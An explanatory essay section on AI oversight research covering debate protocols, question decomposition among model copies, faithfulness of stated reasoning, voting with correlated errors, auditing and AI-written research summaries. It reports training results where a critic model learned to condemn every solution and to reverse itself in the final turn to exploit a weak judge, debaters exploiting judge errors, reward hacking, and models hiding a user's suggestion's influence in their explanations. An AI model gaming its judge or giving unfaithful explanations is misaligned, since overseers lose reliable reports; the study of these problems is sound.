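Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of the first version, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her 2020 report asked how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she objected that the protocol doesn't solve the report's examples, since it was always possible to reject everything that might be obfuscated. This criticism also applies to the corrected version, which can't tell true arguments from false ones when the division is unstable.

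Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because a debater can usually support what it knows with a short, stable argument. She thought it was easy to find exceptions to this second reason, such as a model that learns to translate a language without any example translations. It may prefer one translation because of a pattern across millions of sentences, which it can't present as a few pieces of evidence. The other hope is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where to look if there were an error, as mathematicians would with the proof of a primality test.

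### Debate with trained models

Experiments are needed to determine how often trained models produce obfuscated arguments, but Irving said in 2025 that those run since the original debate paper had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) came closer by training two language models on prover-estimator debate. The prover had to defend an answer to a question about a long passage, and larger models judged the last subclaim. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy was around 60%. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

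In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were mostly irrelevant to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's guesses stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what ordinary training can learn. They may be right, but debaters this weak can't be used to test that explanation, because a prover that can't divide a claim sensibly can't follow an honest strategy or a cleverly dishonest one. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation.

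Larger models have learned from simpler debates. *Research update*, a progress report from July 2026, describes a proposer that solves competition mathematics problems and a critic that attacks the solutions. Both were Qwen models with 30 billion parameters, and a weaker Llama model judged them. The proposer's solutions became more accurate during training, and they improved more than those of a single model trained to convince the judge without an opponent.

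The critic, however, learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes called a solution correct at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. Rejecting a correct solution is the opposite error from accepting an obfuscated argument. The critic resembles the dishonest opponent in the second tunnel case, who insists that something is wrong without showing what. The published results come from one run of each setup, but the same trend appeared more slowly with a stronger judge.

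Other results are more favourable to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper that also used mathematics problems, a single model trained on a judge's ratings kept getting higher ratings, while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training by debate reduced this. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by generating many responses and keeping those that did best with the judge. More rounds of debate helped where the debaters had begun to exploit the judge's mistakes. But improving both sides together had no measurable advantage over improving the proposer against a fixed critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improves on a single adviser only if the judge is capable enough.

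These experiments mostly used mathematics, code and logic, where researchers know the right answers and can measure accuracy. They show that an opponent can help a weak judge, but they weren't designed to test what happens when the opponent knows an answer is wrong but can't say where. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before relying on debate.

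Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind that sketch, has proposed a test in which two debaters can read a textbook's proof but the judge can't. The debaters argue about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge could check every step, find no mistake and still get the answer wrong.

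## Language models that divide questions among copies of themselves

In Pfau's test, a dishonest debater can offer a correct proof that isn't the one in the textbook. A language model's explanation of its own answer can mislead people in a similar way. Developers often have a model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Every step may be true even though something else determined the answer. Stated reasoning is faithful when it reflects what produced the model's answer. People who supervise a model by reading its explanations need them to be faithful as well as correct.

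Dividing the question could help. A model answers from its context, the text available to it at the time. If a copy of the model answers a subquestion in a fresh context, the original question can influence that answer only through the subquestion.

### Whether the answer depends on the explanation

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, compared several ways of getting a model to reason in writing. The model had the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One question they gave the model was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model first writes subquestions, here asking when each band formed. Copies of the model answer these in separate contexts, giving 1996 and 2004. If a later subquestion needs an earlier answer, the model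 inserts that answer and sends out another round of subquestions. Finally, the model reads the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses "yes". In a variant, the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous text, so the original question stays in its context throughout.

The researchers couldn't observe the model's real reasoning, so they tested faithfulness indirectly:

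- They cut the written reasoning short and asked for the answer. A model that already gives its final answer after the first line probably didn't need the rest.
- They had the model put a mistake into one step and continue from there. If The Shins now formed in 2006, a model that relies on its reasoning should answer "no".
- They added a remark in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The model often adopted the suggestion, but the researchers never found an explanation that mentioned it.

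| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher means more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The results come from 1,200 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. Using separate contexts did best on all three tests of faithfulness, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of a chain of thought. The model got 79.7% right when it saw worked examples and then answered directly, so using separate contexts lost about two thirds of the accuracy that a chain of thought had gained over answering directly.

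Separate contexts reduced the effect of the suggested answer because the copies that answered the subquestions weren't given it. But the model still had it when choosing the subquestions and when combining the answers, which probably explains the remaining loss of 9.2 points. The methods differed little under another kind of bias, in which the right answer to every worked example was the first option, and none of the three lost more than three points.

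The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret, because a model that notices a mistake and corrects it in the next line will also keep its answer, and this is scored as ignoring the reasoning. Error correction may explain some of the low figure for chains of thought. Using separate contexts also doesn't explain the subanswers. A reader can see that 1996 comes before 2004, but not why a copy replied 1996.

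The model divided some questions poorly. It sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without more context, got no useful reply, and asked nearly the same question again. At other times the subanswers supported two options and the model picked one without saying why, though these are the cases where a supervisor most needs an explanation.

### Repairing the step that failed

A person who can see each step can also improve it. Reppert and colleagues at Ought described a way to do this in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), using questions about scientific papers. The developer starts with a very simple division, runs it on questions with known answers, and looks through a record of every step to find what went wrong. They then divide the failing step further, or change it otherwise, and run everything again.

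Suppose such a program is asked what the control group in a medical trial received, and it answers "nothing". The developer can see from the record that the step for choosing relevant paragraphs left out the one about the placebo. The developer can then fix that step by having a copy of the model judge each paragraph separately, without changing the steps that worked. If a single model had read the whole paper and given the same answer, the developer would have had to guess whether it missed the paragraph or misread it.

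A human developer designed most of the divisions, and the model made occasional choices. According to *Iterated Decomposition*, the divisions improved results mostly by helping the model make better use of long texts. The method depends on known answers, because the developer wouldn't have looked for a faulty step if the answer "nothing" had seemed right. Developers can therefore build a procedure on questions whose answers people can check, then use it on other questions in the hope that the same steps keep working.

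### A text that no copy reads whole

OpenAI's book project divided the text by a fixed rule. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, MIT, December 2025) describes a system that lets the model decide how to divide it. The system stores the input outside the model's context and lets the model write programs to examine it.

Suppose a city has received 5,000 letters about a new tram line and wants to know how many complain about noise. The system would work roughly like this:

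1. It stores all the letters under a name, such as P, in a programming environment. It tells the model only how long P is, how it begins and how to open parts of it.
2. The model writes a line of code to print a small sample, and sees that every letter starts with a date.
3. It writes a loop that splits P at the dates, sends each letter to another model with the question "Does this letter complain about noise?", and stores the replies.
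4. It writes code to count the replies that say yes, and the system returns the total.

The main model sees only short excerpts and printed results. Because the requests are inside a loop, a few lines of code can produce thousands of them. A model that had to write out each request in words would reach its length limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the main model. The helpers were the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so they weren't strictly copies. In the table, "one level" means helpers answer directly, and "three levels" means they can store text and call helpers of their own.

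| Task | Input, in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Stored text, no helpers | One level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large program (CodeQA) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions that need several of 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classifying every entry and adding up the results (OOLONG) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
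| Finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition (OOLONG-Pairs) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the document task because the documents didn't fit in the 272,000 tokens it could take in at once. Most of the improvement came from storing the documents and searching them with code, which brought the score to 88.0. Dividing the question among helpers added only 3.3 points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when the researchers gave it the documents in a file.

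Helpers mattered much more on OOLONG, where nearly every entry needs its own small judgement. The model did better than GPT-5 reading the whole text when it had helpers, but worse when it had to classify entries by keywords without them. These tasks suit factored cognition unusually well, because each entry makes sense by itself and it is obvious how to divide the work. A method that repeatedly summarises the text to make room for more scored 0.1 on the pairs task, presumably because a summary can't keep every entry.

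Adding levels didn't always help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48.0 on OOLONG with one level but only 26.0 with two. The model often made programming errors, and with two levels its helpers made them too.

Adding one level of helpers raised the average cost of a question on OOLONG from $0.14 to $0.43. On the document task, the system cost $0.99 per question, while having GPT-5-mini read everything would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. A typical run cost less than using GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer cost far more and raised the average.

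### When the model chooses a bad division

Zhang and colleagues also compared how well GPT-5.2 did when it had to work out how to divide a problem itself and when they gave it hints. They used LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many parts that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone, 50.6% with helpers, and 65.6% with both helpers and hints.

The results differed greatly between subjects. On mathematics, the model's score fell from 26.0% alone to 5.6% when it had to organise the work itself, and rose to 32.0% with the hints. The corresponding scores on computer science were 40.4%, 11.0% and 46.0%. On logic and chess, the model improved greatly even without hints, perhaps because ordinary code could solve much of the problem.

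The model and its helpers were the same with and without the hints, so what the model lacked was largely the ability to choose a good division. This supports Wentworth's view that finding the division is the hard part, at least for some kinds of problems. It also shows that a person who understands a type of problem can improve the answers to many questions by supplying a division once.

Models can learn some of this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller eight-billion-parameter model on 1,000 successful records of a large Qwen model working in this way. The records came from tasks unrelated to the test tasks, but the small model's scores rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. The small model learned to divide questions and still calls helpers for every new one, so this isn't distillation. It saves less computation than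 distillation would, but each answer comes with a record of how the model divided the question.

Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, made each helper a full agent that can plan, open files and run code. On a synthetic version of OOLONG with inputs of up to four million tokens, GPT-5 scored 81.36% with this method, up from 71.75% with OpenAI's Codex agent. They report that commercial coding agents have also begun to launch large numbers of subagents from code.

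### A theorem about calling oneself

A model's context limits how much it can keep in view. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, March 2026) gives a theorem on how far division can get around that limit. Any problem that a computer program can solve can also be solved by a model that calls itself many times, with each call holding only the original problem and a few extra symbols. The number of extra symbols grows with the logarithm of the program's running time, so if the program runs 1,000 times longer, each call needs room for only a few more.

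One of the proofs uses the same idea as Hubinger's strategy for weak HCH, where a short question could refer to a very distant step. By contrast, a chain of thought needs a context about as long as the computation.

In theory, a model whose calls can be nested only to a fixed number of levels is no more powerful than a single model that summarises its own work as it goes. When the context grows as a fixed power of the problem's length, both can solve the problems in PSPACE, while a model with unlimited nesting can solve those in EXP.

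The theorem doesn't help find a useful division. It builds the calls from the steps of a program that already solves the problem, so it can't divide a question that nobody knows how to program. The calls may also have to be nested as deep as the computation is long, and they may repeat a great deal of work if there is no way to store answers. Each call still needs room for the input it has to read. The theorem also covers only what some suitable model could compute without mistakes, not whether training would produce that model.

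The researchers' experiments also used known ways of dividing questions. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on puzzles where it had to decide whether statements could be marked true or false so as to meet every condition on a list. The training records showed a standard search, which marks one statement true, passes the simplified puzzle to a copy of the model, and tries false if the copy finds no solution. The trained model answered 98% of the easy puzzles correctly and 64% of hard ones unlike any in its training, where guessing would get 50%. Much larger models got at most 53% of the hard ones, but they hadn't been trained on records of the search, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of division itself.

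In a second experiment, which gives a fairer comparison, researchers trained very small models from scratch to judge who would win from positions in four-by-four Go. A model that divided the search among copies of itself was right in 99.2% of positions, and one that used an ordinary chain of thought was right in 96.9%. When the researchers counted an answer only if the written search was a valid proof, the first model's score fell to 96.9% and the second's to 81.6%. So about one in six of the second model's right answers came with reasoning that didn't prove them.

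### What a copy is better off not seeing

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) suggests why separate contexts might produce sounder reasoning. Despite its similar title, the paper is a follow-up from the group that proved the theorem, not the MIT group. The researchers trained small models on arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. For example, to double 2, square the result and add 1, a model gets 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7. One model could see the full record of the calculation so far, while another saw only the part it was working on.

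On problems like those in training, both models became nearly perfect. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times the length of the longest in training, the model with the full record was right 24.5% of the time and the one with separate contexts was right 99.3% of the time. On calculations more than five times the length of the longest in training, accuracy fell to 9.7% and 76.4%, respectively.

To test whether the models would learn a shortcut, the researchers then chose training problems in which the final answer always equalled a number from deep inside the calculation. The model that had access to this number learned to copy it. When the two no longer matched, its accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the copied number in 92.7% of cases. The model with separate contexts, which had no access to the number, was right 87.3% of the time.

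Something similar probably protected the copies in the Anthropic experiment from the user's wrong suggestion. But a separate context hides useful information as easily as misleading information. A copy asked for the square of 4 doesn't need to see the rest of the calculation, but a copy asked about weeds misses the only fact that matters if it can't see the tutor's malicious link. Whoever divides the question therefore has to know in advance what information each copy can do without.

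### A million moves without a mistake

Even a good division fails if one step in a long series goes wrong and nothing corrects it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a remedy on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, models asked to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six discs but almost always failed with more.

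Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate task. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which were passed to the next call. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. With k = 3, a move is settled if the first three answers match. If one of the three differs, the majority answer needs two more votes in a row to win by the fifth sample.

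Suppose each draw is right with probability p, and every wrong draw gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. The chance that the vote picks the wrong answer is then

(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.99, a lead of one vote gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer. A lead of three gives odds of 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. Over 1,048,575 moves, that still means about one expected mistake, and the whole run succeeds only about 34% of the time. A lead of four gives odds of about 96 million to 1, and the run succeeds about 99% of the time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need only a few more votes per move.

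In the real experiment, the model got about one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate a lead of three should be enough, and the system did complete all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Voting takes fewer samples when each step is small. If each call had to produce 100 moves, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, only about 37% of the samples would be entirely correct, and the system would need many more of them to find enough that matched. Dividing work very finely has this advantage wherever a program can tell that two answers are the same.

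### Votes that are wrong together

The formula assumes that each draw is a fresh chance to be right. Suppose that on one unusual position the model gives the same wrong move 60% of the time. Voting until one move leads by three then picks the wrong move 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten raises that to 98%. More votes only make the system more likely to pick the model's most common answer, so a single position like this among a million would spoil the run.

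Meyerson and colleagues therefore looked for correlated errors, which tend to occur together because they share a cause. They ran 10,000 random steps twice, and the model got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, if the system had accepted every answer, the first two answers to a step would both have been wrong more often than chance would explain. Many of the failed answers were long or badly formatted, and answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. The system therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format and drew new ones. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

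Repeated draws are much less independent on some other tasks. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one did not measurably change the errors for the group it represented worst. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that on a multiple-choice question, a model can choose the same plausible wrong option every time.

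Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten models that judge other models' work make the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. If ρ is that correlation, N judges are worth roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which gives about 3.5 for these ten. However many judges someone added, the result could never exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was higher, and nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

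These figures don't cast doubt on the Hanoi result, because judging another model's work leaves more room for shared misunderstandings than moving a disc. But they make it risky to apply the same formula to questions of judgement. A developer who measures only the average error rate could calculate a 99% chance of success, and the system could still fail on the few steps where all the copies misunderstand the question in the same way.

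The Hanoi experiment also left out the problem of finding a division. The researchers decided what counted as a step and put the strategy into every prompt. They acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one, and that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Because they knew the right move for every position, they could also measure the error rate beforehand and choose k accordingly.

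In another small trial, copies proposed ways to divide the multiplication of large numbers, and other copies voted on the proposals. Meyerson and colleagues call the results promising. Voting can pick the best proposal for a multiplication, but it can't add a consideration that all the proposals lack. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, for instance, the model needed a subtask to check for secret payments, and voting on lists of questions about spreadsheets wouldn't have produced one.

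### What a supervisor can inspect

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work this finely would also make AI safer. Each call has a narrow task and receives little information, so people could audit it and restrict what it does. Coordination between calls towards something harmful would be harder, and small models could do most of the work.

Auditing is easy in the Hanoi case. Each record consists of a position, a move and a new position, and anyone who knows the rules can check it in a few seconds. Checking them all by hand at ten seconds each would take about 2,900 hours, but a short program could do it almost at once. A person or a program can check the records because a rule defines what counts as a correct move.

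Without such a rule, a narrow task can be harder to judge. An auditor who sees only a request to choose the more worrying of two words can't tell whether the answer will serve an honest purpose, and neither could the copy that received the request. To see what the answer was for, the auditor needs access to the whole tree, even if no helper has it.

Recursive language models are more promising in this respect, because the main model's program is a short description of how it divided the question. In the example of the city's letters, the model might save money by sending out only the letters that contain the word "noise". It would then miss a resident who wrote about "the racket at night". Someone could notice this in a minute by reading the code, but not by reading only the final total or a sample of the helpers' replies. The danger is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found that their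 models often used what they already knew to narrow down which parts of the input to send to helpers.

Zhang and colleagues measured scores and costs but did not test whether people who read these records catch more mistakes. They describe safeguards for such systems as largely unexplored. In Lumer and Paul's version, a supervisor has more to examine, because a subagent that can run code may change something as well as report an answer. A benchmark score reflects only the answer.

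*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that when errors are correlated, a system should examine the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting the answers. This is useful only if the reasoning led to the answer, and the tests that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used in 2023 could help check that for the newer systems. A supervisor could take the stored replies about the city's letters, change ten of them from "no" to "yes", and run the last step again. If code adds up the replies, the total must rise by ten. But the main model can also look at the results and write the final answer itself, and if its total stays the same, the supervisor learns that the answer wasn't based on the recorded replies.

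## Relying on summaries of research one has not read

Someone who reads a summary of research usually can't repeat the research. A doctor with a one-paragraph summary of a drug trial hasn't seen the patients' records and may not have time to read the paper. The doctor has to trust that the researchers ran the trial properly and that whoever wrote the summary reported it properly. Philosophers discuss such trust under "testimony", which covers everything people believe because someone told them.

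### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that such beliefs can be rational. If A has good reasons to believe a claim, and B has good reasons to believe that A does, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B cannot assess or even understand A's reasons. People who avoided all such dependence would have to rely on their own crude and untested opinions about most subjects, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

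Hardwig doesn't count B's reasons for trusting an expert as evidence for the expert's claim. When a patient learns that a cardiologist has studied a drug, the case for the drug is no stronger than before. If B trusts C, who trusts A, someone at the end of the chain must therefore have the actual evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues against his view that a layperson who trusts an expert has no evidence. On either view, someone who reads only a summary of a trial depends on both the trial and the summary being sound.

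Researchers depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who examined over two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of them wouldn't know how a given number in the paper was arrived at. He represents such work with a small chain of people:

- A knows m, and B knows n.
- C relies on A for m, and knows that if m is true, so is o.
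- D relies on B for n and on C for o, and knows that if both are true, so is p.
- E relies on D for p.

If this is the only way to find out whether p is true, no one person has all the evidence for it. Hardwig thinks we must say either that D and E know p second-hand, or that the group knows p although no member does. His chain is a tree of helpers in which the helpers are specialists instead of copies of one person, and it works only if each person has good reasons to trust the one below.

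Hardwig thinks a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These grounds all concern motives, but a language model can drop an important qualification when summarising a paper without having any motive, so E needs another way to judge the model.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five are less useful, to different degrees, when the "expert" is a model that has summarised a paper.

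A novice usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because the important steps require expertise. But Goldman thinks that if one of two experts answers every objection and the other can't, the novice may take this as a sign that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a much poorer sign, since debaters and witnesses can practise them. Models can write fluently about papers they have misread, so fluency is no reason to trust a summary. An argument in a summary still helps if the summary quotes the sentence the argument relies on and the reader can look up that sentence.

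Agreement adds less than people expect. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. If expert X believes a hypothesis H, agreement from Y strengthens the case only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Suppose source Y repeats 80% of source X's true claims and 80% of its false ones. Y's agreement then adds no evidence that a claim is true. If Y instead repeats only 20% of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. Two models that summarise the same trial may catch each other's misreadings, though models often make the same mistakes. Their agreement is no evidence that the trial was sound, because both would repeat its conclusion either way.

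Third-party appraisals of people include degrees and professional licences. The nearest equivalent for a model is a published test of its summaries, which is useful if the test covered similar texts and the same version of the model. A journal's reputation is some reason to trust a paper it publishes, but not a summary of that paper, since the journal's reviewers never saw the summary.

Financial interests matter a great deal with human experts. Goldman cites a study of reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model has no financial interest in its answers, but its training may have favoured confident ones, and readers can learn about that bias only if someone measures it. A summary that leaves out who paid for the trial also deprives the doctor of one of the few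 facts about the study that a non-specialist can interpret.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has about an expert. In 2000 an ordinary person couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. Novices can therefore check astronomers' eclipse predictions without learning astronomy. Summaries are easier to test because nobody has to wait. A reader who can't tell whether a drug works can often still open the paper and see whether the patients were adults or children. Of the evidence novices use to judge experts, track records hold up best when the summarizer is a model. But a model's record on medical abstracts is weak evidence of how well it summarizes legal reports, and developers may replace the model before it has much of a record.

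Goldman calls his conclusion mixed because novices often can't find out an expert's track record. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether his approach reliably gives novices a better-justified judgement. This objection is serious when two experts disagree about the world, but weaker when a reader only wants to know whether a summary matches a paper, because the reader can check the paper.

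### What a summary has to preserve

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes the conclusion of a trial of the drug dulaglutide. In young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, whether or not they also took metformin or insulin. The drug had no effect on their body mass index.

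A summary should preserve the claim that the drug did better than a placebo. The trial's conclusion doesn't compare it with other drugs. The summary also has to preserve the claim's scope, because the doctor can't assume the result holds for a 60-year-old or for five years of treatment. Qualifications like these are easy to lose in any subject. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests ways of detecting models' errors, gives the example of a 12% rise in the use of digital advice tools among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region during one quarter. A careless summary would report only that use of the tools rose 12%.

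Readers also need to know how uncertain the result is, and the paper's own abstract may leave some of that out. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed about as common. This is consistent with models removing caution from researchers' drafts, but doesn't prove it. Someone who summarises only the abstract could report it accurately and still sound surer than the evidence allows.

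If researchers disagree, the summary should include the disagreement. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search for sources and write long reports. On debated questions, they often gave one-sided and very confident answers. The deep research tools were less overconfident but still very one-sided. A doctor who reads a one-sided answer has no reason to look for the opposing trials.

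Finally, readers need to be able to check a summary against its sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that each key claim in a machine-written report should link to the specific evidence for it, and that contradictions between sources should stay visible. The doctor can check a linked paragraph in a minute, but if the link is to a 40-page paper, the doctor mostly has to do the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

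### Why good explanation is research

Deciding which details a reader needs takes knowledge of the subject. In the diabetes trial, somebody has to judge whether the two doses matter more than the other medicines the patients took. Olah and Carter (2017) argue in *Research Debt* that explaining research well can take as much effort and understanding as making the discovery, because a good explanation often changes the idea by giving it better notation or dividing it up more clearly. They therefore think a field can't leave this work to less skilled people and should recognize it as a research contribution.

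Olah and Carter use the term "research debt" for the accumulated lack of explanatory work. A writer explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If an extra ten hours of writing saves each of 1,000 readers five minutes, the readers save about 83 hours in total. When researchers skip this work, each newcomer has to struggle through the same ideas, and people specialise more narrowly because they can't keep up with everyone else. Olah and Carter think the main obstacle is that researchers who want to write explanations have no career path and get little credit.

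Olah and Carter argue from experience and include no measurements, but their calculation about readers is sound. It applies equally to mistakes, since an error in a summary with 1,000 readers can mislead all of them. Using models to write summaries reduces the effort of writing, but it doesn't necessarily provide what Olah and Carter wanted, because a shorter version of a confusing paper can be just as confusing.

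### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts, drawn from a set of 200, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. Two specialists then looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

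- A statement about a particular group becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense becomes one in the present tense, so "did not" becomes "does not".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed. The table below gives the numbers with at least one broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. For the last column, the model was told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

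| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Across the models that received both requests, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of an elephant, but they didn't test this. Minimizing randomness in the models' word choice reduced those odds by 76%.

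For the full articles, they compared three models' summaries with those that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries weren't significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries were "almost 5 times as likely" as the experts' to contain a broad conclusion, but this figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, rather than 97%. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have overgeneralized more.

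The study counted any broadening as an error, even when the evidence justified it. Most of the changes were fairly mild. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised the 200 abstracts after a simple request, it made a specific statement general in 51 cases and changed the past tense to the present in 41, but it added a recommendation in only five. "Coffee does not increase extra heartbeats" is broader than "coffee did not", but few readers would act differently as a result. The study reports no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the abstracts, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet had broad conclusions in 40 of the 100 medical summaries, twice as many as the abstracts. The test may have been too weak to confirm that difference.

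All these models are now old, but at the time the newer ones were mostly worse than the older ones, so we shouldn't assume the problem has gone away. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated general statements about science more highly than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting research, while people clearly didn't. A model that rates general statements as more credible may also be more likely to write them.

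### From 26 weeks to a general truth

LLaMA's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. Suppose a clinic uses summaries like this to prepare a one-page briefing on 30 drugs, and a second model shortens each summary to one line: "Dulaglutide is safe and effective for type 2 diabetes."

| | Trial's conclusion | First summary (real) | Second summary (invented) |
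|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Young people with type 2 diabetes | Young people with type 2 diabetes | Anyone with type 2 diabetes |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week | Missing | Missing |
| Period | 26 weeks | Missing | Missing |
| Comparison | Placebo | Missing | Missing |
| Benefit | Better blood sugar control | Better blood sugar control | "Effective" |
| Body mass index | No effect | Missing | Missing |
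| Safety | Not in the quoted conclusion | "Safe" | "Safe" |

The second model dropped only the patients' age and the kind of benefit, so anyone who compared its line with the first summary might accept it. OpenAI's book project judged its higher-level summaries this way, against the text the model had received. The first summary had already left out more, and nothing in it shows that anything is missing.

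A doctor with an overweight 15-year-old patient might now choose the drug partly in the hope of weight loss, although the trial found no effect on body mass index. Other studies might support the line in the briefing, but this trial doesn't.

The clinic could avoid the second loss by giving the second model the trial's own conclusion along with the summary, just as adding sentences from the original text helped when models merged summaries of novels.

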